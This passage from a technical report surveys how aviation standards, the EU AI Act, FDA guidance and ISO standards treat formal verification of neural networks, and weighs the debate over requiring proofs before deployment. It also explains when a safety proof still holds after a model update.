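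Industry is writing a more detailed standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Longuet and colleagues still described it as ongoing work in September 2025. Unlike most research papers, the standard uses "stability" to mean local robustness and "robustness" to mean behaviour near the edge of the conditions for which the system was designed.

According to Cofer's 2023 outline of the draft, developers must check both, as well as the network's performance on new inputs. For simple networks, he suggests ruling out unintended behaviour with formal methods, mathematical reasoning or extremely dense data. Dense data quickly becomes impractical, since testing 100 values of each of the five ACAS Xu inputs in every combination takes 10 billion runs.

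Cofer thinks this approach could support even the most critical functions if the network has only a few well-defined sensor inputs. He suggests that ordinary testing might be enough for functions whose failure would have only minor effects. Complex networks, such as those that process images, cannot yet meet the requirements for critical functions.

### Rules outside aviation

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. It requires measures, where appropriate, against inputs designed to make a model err, and lists backup and fail-safe plans among the ways to achieve robustness. It does not mention formal proof or set a perturbation budget.

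These duties do not apply yet. As The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including safety components in the supply of water and electricity, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval under other EU laws. Article 15 does not apply directly to aircraft and cars, because the Act leaves them to their own sector rules. When the EU revises those rules, it has to take the Act's requirements into account.

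In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance for medical devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. The FDA asks manufacturers for evidence on data, performance and cybersecurity, and includes deliberately misleading inputs among the threats. It does not ask for a formal proof. A manufacturer could still submit one as supporting evidence, but would also have to show how well the device performs on representative patients.

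ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, is an international standard on formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. Its use is voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires it. Fink and colleagues write that ISO/IEC 24029, the automotive specification ISO/PAS 8800 and the technical report ISO/IEC 5469 all recommend formal methods for high-risk systems. By contrast, IEC 61511, the safety standard for the process industry, does not cover neural networks in safety systems, so it gives an engineer at a chemical plant no route for approving one, even if it has been formally verified.

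| Document | Status | Role of formal proof |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, issue 2 | Guidance, with rules in preparation | Accepted as possible evidence |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Still in preparation in September 2025 | One option in Cofer's outline |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Law, with duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Not mentioned |
| FDA draft guidance on AI-enabled devices | Draft from January 2025, not binding | Not requested |
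| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Published in 2023, voluntary | Its main subject |

None of these documents makes a formal proof a general condition of approval. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes statistical certification instead, gives two reasons against relying on proofs. The first is that exact verification is NP-complete and therefore, it argues, unworkable beyond a few thousand neurons. Modern tools can handle larger networks than that. Fink and colleagues report proofs for networks with tens of thousands of ReLUs, and one VNN-COMP test uses an image network with 138 million parameters, although some of the properties in that test allow only a single pixel to change.

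The second reason is that a verifier, unlike a statistical test, needs the network's structure and weights, which an outside assessor may not have. The developer could run the verifier and hand over the result, but the assessor would have to trust that the verified network is the one in the product.

### Should deployment require a proof?

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue for much stronger guarantees than any of these rules require. They propose three components: a mathematical model of the world the system acts in, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof others can check. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm rather than certainty. The group includes Szegedy, who reported the first adversarial images, and Barrett, who helped develop Reluplex.

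They argue that testing is not enough, because a tester cannot try every situation in advance and waiting for failures is too dangerous when a system is powerful enough to cause severe harm. The lane-keeping study supports this on a small scale, since all three controllers had a fault that ordinary performance figures did not reveal.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, replies that a proof about symbols can establish safety in the physical world only if engineers have an accurate model and accurate measurements of the starting conditions. He argues that nobody can supply either in enough detail for the most serious threats from AI, which can involve biology or human behaviour.

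The industrial projects mostly support Dickson's view of where the difficulty lies. Three of them had problems that a faster verifier would not have solved. In the satellite study, the verifier resolved every query, but the team could not establish exactly which histograms a disturbance can cause. In the parking study, the verifier was capable, but the list of dangerous commands was poor. For the bearing, it is still unclear whether properties at test points represent the rest.

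But his conclusion is less convincing for systems with a narrow task. Engineers can describe a lane or a minimum distance between aircraft in a few inequalities, and they can measure how far the real plant departs from the model. Tests also depend on assumptions about the world, since their results apply only to conditions like those sampled. Engineers must at least write down the assumptions behind a proof, so others can challenge them.

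Counterexamples are useful even if the model is imperfect, because engineers can replay them in a better simulator or on a test track to find out whether the failures are real. But one wrong assumption can invalidate a proof without any visible sign.

Systems whose task involves images or human intentions, such as the instruction-following robot arms, are harder to verify. If regulators required a proof today, developers would have to keep these robots off the market or prove only a narrower property, for example that a fallback controller stops the arm near a person.

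A general requirement for "formal verification" would also be easy to meet without improving safety. The six parking checks used a respected verifier and succeeded, but each covered only one input. A useful rule would have to specify the property, the set of inputs, the time span and, for controllers, the model of the plant. It would also have to specify who sets the budget, because a developer who sets it alone could choose the largest value for which the proof succeeds.

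### After a model update

Developers often retrain a network after release, and a proof about the old weights does not automatically hold for the new ones. Sometimes the old margin is large enough to cover the change. Take the two-input network from the section on proofs, and give its two ReLUs output weights w1 and w2:

y = w1 · ReLU(x1 + x2) − w2 · ReLU(x1 − x2)

Originally both output weights were 1, and linear relaxation proved that y is at least 0.05. Within the allowed inputs, the first ReLU is at most 2.3 and the second at most 1.3. If retraining changes each output weight by no more than 0.01, y changes by at most 0.01 · (2.3 + 1.3) = 0.036, so the new network is still safe, with a margin of 0.014. If the weights change by 0.02, y could change by as much as 0.072, which is more than the proven 0.05, and the verifier has to run again.

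In practice, retraining usually changes all the weights, so engineers will mostly have to repeat the whole proof. For small systems such as the cruise controller or ACAS Xu, this usually takes seconds or minutes. Writing the specification takes far more human work, but engineers can reuse much of it for the next version, whereas they have to restart a fleet test from zero.

Approval rules allow for some planned changes. In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA lets a manufacturer submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes future modifications and how the manufacturer will test them. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but exempts changes to systems that continue to learn if the provider defined and documented those changes at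 the first assessment.

Formal properties would fit well into such plans, because a manufacturer can run the same checks on every version and reject any that fails. The properties may still need to change. If developers add a sensor or alter the preprocessing, the old input ranges no longer describe what the network receives. Longuet and colleagues, for instance, would have to generate new histogram limits after any change to the code that builds the histograms. And if the update responds to a new type of fault in the field, local proofs around the old test recordings may include no examples of it.
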